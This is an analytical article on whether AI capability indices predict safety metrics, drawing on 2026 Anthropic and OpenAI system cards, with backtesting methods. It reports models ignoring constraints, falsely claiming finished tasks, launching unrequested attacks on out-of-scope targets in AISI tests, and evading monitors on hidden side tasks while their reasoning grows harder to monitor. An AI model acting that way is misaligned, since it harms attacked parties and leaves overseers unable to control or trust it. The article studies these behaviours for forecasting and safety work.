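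Anthropic kept adjusting Mythos Preview's training, so a single row for the model combines versions that behaved differently. The company found no clear cover-ups by the final version, yet it still judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", partly because the model was better at working around restrictions and people gave it more autonomy.

### From "very low" to "low"

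Anthropic's later system cards extend the comparison of behavioural tests with its stated level of alignment risk. The table adds entries from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Date (2026) | Result of behavioural tests | Stated alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Best so far | Very low, but higher than before |
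| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Better than Opus 4.7, similar to Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Mythos 5 | June | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Behind Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Best so far | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 | Low |

The behavioural results followed capability only loosely. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5, although their AECI was nearly the same. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, but it did slightly worse than Opus 5. It went along with misuse more readily and was less honest when instructed to state falsehoods it judged harmless. However, it ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. An overall audit score doesn't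 show that some behaviours improved while others got worse.

Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August, between the last two releases in the table. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report moved the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

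New evidence about existing models changed the rating, and no index score would have predicted that change. The rating also has so few levels that it leaves little for a forecaster to fit. It can also change because of an error. Anthropic first described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 card, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. A dataset built from the first edition would wrongly show a rise to "low" with Mythos 5 and a fall back to "very low" with Sonnet 5 on 30 June.

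Writing about an earlier release, the blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities were improving faster than alignment techniques and that the risk would keep rising until it led to a disaster. On this view, a long run without disaster is only weak evidence of safety. The August revision offers some support, since Anthropic raised its risk estimate because of incidents, even though audit results had been good. But the revision doesn't show that the risk itself rose between July and August, because Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty.

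### OpenAI's releases

Anthropic's July card also reports Gray Swan benchmark results for two successive generations of OpenAI models. An attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so resistance hardly changed between them. The two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were less resistant, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models through their public services, where extra safeguards may have been active.

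More tests cover the next step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The Zero Energy results showed that Astra is clearly the more capable attacker. The last row of the table comes from AISI and the others from OpenAI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 12.2% | 4.2% |
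| Serious misalignment flags in simulated coding work | reference level | about half as many |
| Completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A model's hallucination rate is how often it states something false as fact. This rate fell as OpenAI's models became more capable, but Anthropic found that Opus 5 hallucinated slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall (The Next Web, 2026).

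Accuracy and hallucination rates can rise together because a model can decline to answer. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its successor answers 75 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 10. How often a model declines depends partly on its training, so the index may be better at predicting how many questions a model answers correctly than how many it answers wrongly.

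The misalignment flags come from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, described in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also found that Astra responded more safely than Sol to difficult harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Most safety metrics therefore improved with capability on OpenAI's own tests.

### Did GPT-6 Astra stay within its limits?

AISI found a change in the opposite direction. On 28 September it reported a fully simulated test in which a model could complete a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or suppliers the victim relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 6.3% of runs for Sol and 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched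 off.

The rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would match AISI's figures even though both models tried equally often. Astra might also have tried more often. Telling which explanation is right would take separate counts of attempts and completions, rather than AISI's completion rates alone.

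Astra must have attempted the attack in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, so the 0% in OpenAI's test doesn't apply to every setting. The two tests used different tasks, and AISI tested a pre-release version. OpenAI built its test in response to the July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A developer that trains against a known failure may fix that failure without fixing others like it.

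A rate of zero also has a margin of error. If OpenAI saw no failures in 100 independent runs, the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 3%. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which evaluations it had built after training, since a model may do well on situations similar to those it trained on.

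A forecaster predicting whether OpenAI's next model will stay within its authorised scope could thus find a falling or a rising trend, depending on the test. Neither test covers enough releases to fit a line. AISI's figure is probably the better guide to how much harm Astra could do without safeguards, because it counts completed attacks. OpenAI's figure is closer to a measure of propensity, but only for one type of task.

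### Harder to monitor

The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. These models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, usually with the help of other programs. Monitorability, which is how reliably these checks detect problems, got worse in this release, although most of OpenAI's other safety metrics improved.

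A loss of monitorability can make other metrics look better than they are. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would produce half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. This could partly explain why flags halved in OpenAI's coding simulation, if the flags depended on the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic also found that an early version of Mythos Preview was noticeably better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 is among the company's most capable models at such tasks and at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. However, Opus 5 doesn't fit a steady trend, because it has a higher AECI than most earlier models but evaded detection less often than Mythos Preview.

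Concealment is partly a skill, so it may well tend to rise with an aggregate benchmark index. But in these tests the model is told to hide something, and a model that can hide a task when asked may not do so unprompted.

### Models missing from the history

Release histories leave out models that the developer decided not to release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The next Astra model in the public history is GPT-6.2, so a table of releases would omit GPT-6.1 and its failure in testing.

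Suppose a developer trains five models in turn with failure rates of 5%, 12%, 7%, 20% and 6%, and releases only those below 10%. The public history of 5%, 7% and 6% looks low and stable, but the average over all five models is 10%. If the two unreleased models had unusually high index scores, the public data would also hide a link between capability and failure.

The published figures may still be a good measure of the risk to customers, who use only the models that passed, but they are a worse measure of the risk inside the company. Anthropic's staff were already using early versions of Mythos Preview when the worst incidents happened. The company also has an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models and that it doesn't plan to release.

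## Can a bend in the index show that AI is speeding up AI research?

How fast an index rises can be evidence about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says a model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). Dramatically faster AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace, also counts if automated research is the likely reason.

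The policy is meant to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. More staff or computing power would also speed up progress, but without creating such a loop. Anthropic therefore counts only the acceleration that AI causes.

An analyst who wants to use an index as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has to establish three claims: that the index bent upwards, that AI progress sped up, and that AI caused the speed-up. The index can bend upwards when progress hasn't sped up, and progress can speed up for reasons other than AI.

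### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced a measure called the slope ratio in its system card for Mythos Preview. To calculate it, Anthropic takes the AECI of each of its models at the best reasoning setting and drops any model that did not beat all earlier ones. It plots the rest against date, picks one of them as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

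Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three preceding frontier models as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The policy gives a doubling as its example, and whether the slope appears to have doubled depends on the choice of breakpoint.

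One unusual model can produce this whole range. Nine days later, in the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The slope was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate.

Suppose every earlier model had been exactly on that line. A later line starting at Opus 4.6 would have to climb 8.1 points in the 61 days before Mythos Preview, or 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3.6. A later line starting at Opus 4.5 covers 134 days and has to fit Opus 4.6 as well, so its best-fitting slope is about 26 points a year and the ratio is 1.9. Both ratios are close to Anthropic's published figures, even though only one model is off the trend.

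The ratio also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 30 days later, the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6.

Anthropic checked how stable the result was by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Mythos Preview's AECI also has wide error bars because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it.

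### A jump or a faster pace?

A single jump and a lasting increase in pace look the same when only one model is above the trend, but they imply different scores for later models. If the pace had doubled from Opus 4.6 onwards, new frontier models would be about 2.3 points above the old trend line in early April, 4.6 in early June and 6.3 in late July. After a single jump, they would stay a constant distance above it.

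Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. It scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. Including it would lower the ratio of 3.6 in the example above to about 2.3. The method keeps only models that set a new record, so a model that returns to the old trend can't lower the ratio.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such models out, since the threshold concerns the most capable model a developer can build. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's extra points to its larger size and uses the gap between the two models to roughly estimate the effect of that size. On this account, Anthropic made a one-time gain of about five points by moving to a larger class of model, and progress within each class continued at the old pace.

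Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the AECI and kept its earlier conclusion about automated research without surveying staff again.

Mythos 5, in June, was a better test because it set a new record. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that capability was rising at a roughly constant rate with no further acceleration, as we would expect after a single jump. However, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's AECI extends about four points in each direction. A doubled pace would have put Mythos 5 about 4.6 points above the line, compared with 5.8 for a jump, so we can't distinguish the two from its score alone. The stronger evidence for a jump is that Mythos Preview was already so far above the line in April and that the distance did not clearly grow.

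The summer's other models changed little. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. But Opus 5's AECI was 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5's, so a strict rule of keeping every model that sets a record would include it, even though that difference is far smaller than the error bars.

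### The same models on the public index

The public ECI contains none of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so it offers a partial check. The table uses the values that Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026. A line through those values for Anthropic's nine record-setting models, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, has a slope of 14.0 points a year, and all nine lie within about two points of it.

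| Model | Release (2026) | Public ECI | Distance from Anthropic's earlier line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | +0.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | +0.3 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | +4.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 155.9 | −2.8 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | +2.0 |

The public index shows much the same pattern as the AECI. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are on the old line, and the Mythos-class model, Fable 5, is well above it. Opus 5 is between them, 2.0 points above the line. This similarity makes it unlikely that Anthropic's internal benchmarks created the jump. The check is not fully independent, because most of the roughly 300 models in the AECI fit come from Epoch AI's public data.

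On the public index, the jump brought Anthropic up to Epoch AI's trend for the best model from any developer, which rises by about 14 points a year. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below that trend in February, and Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, less than a point below Fable 5. The frontier kept advancing at its usual pace while Anthropic caught up, so a bend in one developer's scores is weak evidence that the whole field has sped up.

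### The bend of 2024

The public index bent earlier, when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year on the ECI, a little over twice the 6 points a year gained by the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. By slope alone, this was a doubling of the kind Anthropic's policy describes, but the likely cause was a new way of training and running models.

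Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this bend on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The team prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create an apparent acceleration:

- only the models that set a record on release;
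- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records;
- a daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

The last method helps keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress. If a developer splits one large upgrade into four small ones, the data contain four points instead of one, but the daily line hardly changes.

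For each version of the data, Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to fit past noise does badly on this test.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit three of the measures best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line fit best. This difference could be real, because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to detect a bend.

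Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, but they imply that growth will keep speeding up, whereas the pair of lines implies steady growth from now on. The September data favour steady growth, because the 13 record-setting reasoning models on the ECI all lie within about 2.2 points of one straight line and the latest are not clearly above it.

### How soon would a new bend show?

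Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, for which they set the true rate of progress, and found that the method can detect a rapid speed-up. The fit therefore does not simply smooth a bend away. Artificial scores are easier to analyse than real ones, however, because they follow rules that the researchers chose. Real scores are also selectively reported, and hard benchmarks are scarce.

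Epoch AI's forecast for the public index gives a rough idea of the delay. In June 2026, its 90% range for the next record extended about 5 points above the trend, and the range slowly widens over time. If the frontier's pace had doubled that month, the gap between new records and the old trend would have grown by 14 points a year, and a typical record would have taken about five months to leave the range. By then, developers would have made as much progress as they used to make in ten months.

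A later best ECI score, 173, is harder to interpret. It comes from Epoch AI's undated page *Claude Opus 4.7*. The September trend predicts about 169 for early December 2026, with a range from 165 to 175, so a score of 173 then would be high but not a clear break from the trend. The page also lists Opus 4.7 at 157, about a point above its September score, so part of the gap between 173 and the trend may come from a refit that raised many models' scores at once.

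### Does a bend mean faster progress?

The most basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to capability measures in general. Suppose five models released at equal intervals score 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. The slope ratio at the third model is 2. Halving every distance above 120 keeps the models in the same order but changes the scores to 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the ratio becomes 1.

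Time horizons pose the same problem. If the horizon doubles every four months, its chart curves steeply upwards in hours but is straight on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm before it looks for acceleration, so "acceleration" means that the doubling time is getting shorter. This is a stricter test than whether the number of hours added each month is rising.

A scale can create a false bend only if it is stretched more in one part than in another. Changing the units by a constant factor multiplies both slopes equally, so their ratio stays the same. Anthropic's estimate of its earlier slope fell from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year between two system cards. The company had also corrected which Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it set to 130. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, that correction alone would shrink every gain by about a fifth without changing the slope ratio.

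The formula behind the index limits that kind of stretching. Each benchmark's scores must follow the same S-shaped curve, and the spacing between models must fit all the benchmarks at once. Halving the distances between models above 120 would put a kink in the curve of every benchmark that spans that point. This is only a partial answer, because a different curve fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well, and the spacing at the top of the scale depends on a few hard benchmarks.

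An uneven scale probably doesn't explain Fable 5's jump above Anthropic's earlier models on the public index. If the scale were stretched above about 155, every developer's trend would bend upwards on reaching that range. But the frontier passed 155 in December 2025 and continued along the same line.

The choice of benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Anthropic calls it the greatest uncertainty in its measurement, because another equally reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on particular tests, but it can't correct for a bias in the whole collection, because every random sample would share it. If most of the tests involve coding, for example, an improvement mainly in coding will look like a general acceleration.

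For the same reason, bends in several series may count as only one piece of evidence. The ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index both use FrontierMath, and the ECI also tests many of the same skills as METR's tasks. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. A better reinforcement learning method would bend all three series even if other skills kept improving at the old pace.

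The bend appears in several measures and predicted later data well, which is strong evidence that progress in checkable programming and mathematics sped up after 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A series built from those tasks would test general acceleration much more independently than another index of mathematics or code.

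### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards by the time of Mythos Preview and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. If that is accurate, it explains the bend without a feedback loop. Anthropic showed further details to outside reviewers but did not publish them because they would reveal its research. Interviews about particular advances could also miss small amounts of help with many minor tasks, such as writing code for experiments.

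Anthropic also points out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is true, but AI could still have caused the bend. It does mean that a slope measured at release can't show whether the new model is the one that starts the loop.

Third, making researchers more productive speeds up progress by much less, because new ideas also need computing power for large-scale tests. In a survey, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would require a productivity effect roughly ten times larger.

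Anthropic's conclusion is sensitive to how strongly productivity gains speed up progress, which is difficult to measure. If the speed of progress is multiplied by the productivity gain raised to a power ε, then a doubling at a 40-fold gain implies that ε is about 0.19. With that value, a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. A fourfold gain would make progress about 1.7 times as fast if ε were 0.4, and twice as fast if ε were 0.5.

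The survey figure is also uncertain. The Opus 4.7 card describes the survey as an informal, voluntary staff poll with 130 responses, and warns against treating quick reactions as reliable figures. Fourfold is also probably too large to use in explaining a bend, because it compares Mythos Preview with no AI, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the period of the earlier line. If older models had already doubled their productivity, the new model would only double it again, and with ε at 0.19 progress would speed up by about 14%.

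Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. The company acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

The company decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This judgment didn't depend on the index. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The results of an outside test were more mixed. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and the testers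 estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. They noted that the project had unusually clear and fast feedback, unlike much AI research.

This evidence makes human research and a larger model more likely explanations of the jump than a feedback loop. Opus 4.7 returned to the old line, which fits that view but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic released the model only nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and about seven weeks after staff began using an early version. Mythos 5 had more time to benefit from Mythos Preview, and it showed no clear further acceleration.

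The index can also rise in a straight line while AI is speeding up research. Anthropic treats the absence of any acceleration as good evidence that AI is not speeding up its progress, but that inference requires everything else that drives progress to stay steady. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have cut the pace from 14 points a year to 7, but AI assistance kept it at 14. The index would show no acceleration, even though the pace was twice what it would have been without AI.

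More direct measurements of AI's contribution would help in both cases, and Anthropic said in May that it expected to focus on them. In June, it reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic does not publish those measures, so outsiders can check the bend in the public index much more easily than they can check Anthropic's explanation for it.

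## How can a forecaster test whether an index tracks a safety metric?

Before relying on an index for the next release, a forecaster can test whether it would have predicted the metric for past releases better than simpler methods that don't use it. The results may show that the index is useful or that it predicts no better than the release date, or they may be inconclusive.

### Choices to make before looking at the data

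Before seeing any results, the forecaster should write down the metric, its scoring rule, the expected direction of the relationship, the models to include and the result that would count as success. Someone who has already seen the results can pick the combination of these choices that looks best. If a forecaster tries ten unrelated combinations and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

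One workable test is to require the index to have a lower error than every simple method, both in a backtest and when the forecaster leaves out each developer in turn. If release date has as low an error as the index, the verdict is "no better than the date". If leaving out a single forecast changes which method has the lowest error, the verdict is "undecidable".

A fixed criterion is only useful if the forecaster sticks to it. Zhu fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data, and kept the 15-point threshold for the effect of date adjustment when the main result narrowly missed it. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge its growth curves by their errors over the following six months, although it also calculated errors for four other periods.

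### Preparing the data

If the metric is one of the index's inputs, the forecaster has to remove it and refit the index, because otherwise the metric would be partly correlated with itself. In a plain average of ten unrelated benchmarks, each has a correlation of 0.32 with the average only because the average includes it.

Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices use only benchmarks that are also in the general ECI, so they will correlate with it automatically. Its cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, includes many that the general ECI does not. But Epoch AI rescales all its specialised indices to the level of the general one, so according to *Domain-specific ECI*, similar growth in two of them doesn't show that the underlying skills are improving at the same rate.

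The forecaster should then collect index values as Epoch AI published them before each release. Each refit can change the values, so later ones contain information that nobody had at the time. In an earlier edition of the ECI table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In the September 2026 edition, it scored 153.06, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1, because results that arrived in between made the highest values implausible. If the time horizon doubles every five points, the earlier score implies a horizon about 14% longer than the later score does.

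Forecasters who have no old copies of the index can refit it for each past date, using only the scores that were public by then. Zhu avoided a similar leak by recalculating the factors each time without the models whose scores the factors were used to predict.

Success and failure rates need a transformation because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The usual choice is the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

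A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and equal steps on the logit scale become smaller steps in percentage points near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 98% adds 1.69. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages.

The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite. Epoch AI replaces such scores with 0.1% or 99.9% for its fit, but the choice of replacement can influence a regression with few data points. Replacing 0% with 0.1% gives a logit of −6.9, while replacing it with 1% gives −4.6. It is safer to mark these scores as floor or ceiling results, treat them as limits rather than exact values, and check whether the conclusion changes without them.

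A forecaster should also give less weight to scores near 0% or 100%, because they are noisier on the logit scale. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a score of 95% is about 2.3 times as noisy on that scale as one of 50%.

### Three baselines

A forecast from the index should compete with three simple methods:

- **No change.** The next model has the same value of the metric as the developer's last one.
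- **The metric's own trend.** The forecaster extends a line through the developer's past values.
- **Release date alone.** The forecaster uses date in place of the index, with a slope estimated from all developers' models.

The first baseline is hard to beat when a metric is noisy or changes slowly. The second shows whether the index is worth using for a developer with a long history. Only the third shows whether the index adds information beyond the date, since any two series that rise over the same years will correlate. For a single developer, the second and third are the same line, so testing them separately requires several developers.

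An index can clear the third hurdle. In Zhu's held-out test, an average of other benchmarks explained much more of the variation than timing and scale did. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, forecasts based on a model's known index value had a typical error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 15 for forecasts based only on its release date. When the index value was itself forecast, the errors for frontier models were about 8 and 12 points, respectively. A forecaster should run both versions, because the index value is available on launch day but has to be forecast before then.

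### Backtesting and scoring

In a release-by-release backtest, the forecaster fits every method to the earliest releases, predicts the next one, adds the real result to the data and repeats. This imitates real forecasting, whereas an R-squared calculated on all the releases uses a line already fitted to the later ones. Epoch AI waited until each curve had at least four or five data points before making the first prediction.

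The forecaster then leaves out one developer at a time, estimates the slope from the others and predicts the safety metric for the omitted developer's models. If the slope predicts well only for the developers used to estimate it, it may reflect something particular to them.

A common summary of the errors in point forecasts is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so it helps to report the average absolute error as well. The errors should be on the transformed scale, since a miss of two percentage points is small at 50% but very large at 1%.

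Forecasters should also check whether the result depends on a single release. Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn and counted how often another curve outperformed the best one. It kept any curve that did so in at least 5% of the trials on its list of best performers.

An 80% interval should contain the result about 80% of the time, but a forecaster could achieve this with intervals too wide to be useful. The interval score penalises both faults:

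score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the interval missed

Here α is the share of results that should fall outside the interval, or 0.2 for an 80% interval, and lower scores are better. If the measured rate is 23%, an interval from 10% to 20% scores 10 + 10 × 3 = 40, while a wider one from 5% to 25% scores 20. Counting hits alone is a weak test of calibration when there are few past forecasts, because five perfectly calibrated 80% intervals will contain three or fewer of the five results about a quarter of the time.

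### Comparing levels, changes and date-adjusted values

A backtest shows which method did best but not why. To find out why, the forecaster compares the sign of the relationship between the index and the safety metric in three versions of the data: the raw values, the changes from one release to the next, and the values adjusted for date.

| Levels | Changes | After date adjustment | Likely explanation |
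|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | As expected | As expected | The index probably adds information to the date |
| As expected | Near zero | Near zero | A common trend, or a real link that date adjustment and noise have hidden |
| As expected | Opposite | As expected | A delay between the index and the metric, or noise |
| As expected | Opposite | Opposite | A common trend that hides a relationship in the other direction |
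| Near zero or opposite | As expected | As expected | Lasting differences between developers that hide the link |

The second pattern supports using the release date, unless the forecaster has reason to expect the pace of progress to change. With the third, the forecaster may want to pair each change in the metric with an earlier change in the index, but the result counts as evidence only if the delay was part of the original plan. In the last case, the forecaster should use the slope within developers.

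"Near zero" should mean that the data rule out a relationship large enough to matter. If the interval runs from strongly negative to strongly positive, a forecaster can't interpret the sign of the estimate.

### How little one history can prove

Nine releases give only eight changes from one release to the next. To pass the usual 5% test, the correlation between changes in the index and changes in the safety metric must then be stronger than 0.71, whether positive or negative. Six releases give five changes, which need a correlation stronger than 0.88. Noisy measurements rarely correlate that strongly, even when the underlying relationship is real.

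If the true correlation between changes were 0.5, it would be useful to a forecaster, but a sample of eight changes would pass the test only about a quarter of the time. The forecaster would need about 29 changes for an 80% chance of passing. With eight changes, the sample correlation must be above 0.71 to pass, so any passing result would exaggerate the relationship.

Even these figures are too optimistic when most of the variation is measurement noise. If noise raises one model's result, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small, so successive changes aren't independent. If both series are mostly noise, eight changes contain about as much information as five or six independent ones.

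A backtest on a short history has similar limits. If the index and a baseline were equally good, the index would be closer to the actual result in all five of five forecasts about 3% of the time, and in at least four 19% of the time, so winning four out of five is weak evidence. A strong relationship in a small sample can also disappear when more models are added, as Wang and Han found when they went from seven models to 18.

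### Partial pooling across developers

Data from several developers can help, but treating them all as identical can give the wrong slope, and treating them separately leaves too little data for each. Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates a developer's slope as a weighted average of that developer's own slope and the average across developers:

estimate = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

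w = (spread)² / ((spread)² + (standard error)²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true slopes across developers, and the standard error measures the uncertainty in this developer's own slope. The fewer or less precise a developer's results, the more its estimate moves from its own slope toward the average.

For example, suppose the average slope is −0.2 with a spread of 0.1, and a developer with only three tested models has a slope of +0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. Then w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.06, so the estimate is −0.18. This is close to the average because the developer's data are too noisy to support a reversal.

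Epoch AI uses the same idea within the ECI. It estimates from all the benchmarks how much slopes and noise levels typically vary, which keeps the slope and noise estimates for a benchmark with few scores from becoming extreme.

Partial pooling assumes that the developers' slopes come from a common distribution, so before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect any one developer's slope to be higher or lower than the others. This assumption does not hold if one developer trains specifically against the failure, and pooling would pull that developer's slope towards an average that doesn't apply to it. Two or three developers are also too few to estimate well how much the slopes vary, so the forecaster has to assume a plausible value and test others.

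### Placebo tests

A placebo test repeats the analysis with something that can't have had the supposed effect. If the placebo appears to work just as well, the method is detecting something other than that effect.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, applied this test to new AI models' effect on programmers' output. They studied 802 programmers at one business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured output by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes a programmer submits for inclusion in a product. The frontier models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study. If a new model raised output, monthly pull requests should have stepped up after its release and stayed higher.

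The estimated steps were −12%, −19% and +85% after accounting for each programmer's accumulated AI use and a company-wide productivity target. The team then replaced the three releases with a fake one in August 2025, when no model came out. Its estimated effect was −21%, larger in magnitude than two of the three estimates for real releases.

He and colleagues concluded that the method was picking up drift over time, which they could not separate from the models' effects. They didn't trust the 85% rise either, because the company's use of AI was growing steeply in the same months. Adjusting for the calendar also reduced their estimate of the effect of adopting AI from about 42% to 22%, which was still clearly above zero.

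The study also used a placebo outcome, the submission of new features, because defects can't explain an increase in those. In the week after a programmer's AI-written pull request went into the product, the same programmer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests, and 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Programmers were busier after AI-written pull requests, but they did not spend disproportionately more of their effort on fixes. The increase in bug fixes alone therefore doesn't show that AI-written code had more defects.

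A forecaster can use both a placebo predictor and a placebo outcome. One way to create a placebo predictor is to repeatedly shuffle the index values among models from the same developer, refitting the line each time. If the shuffled values often give a slope as steep as the real one, the real slope is weak evidence that the index tracks the safety metric. A placebo outcome is a measure that capability shouldn't affect but that has also changed over the years, such as the length of a developer's system cards. If the index predicts this measure as well as it predicts the safety metric, both results probably come from a common trend.

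### A complete test on eight models

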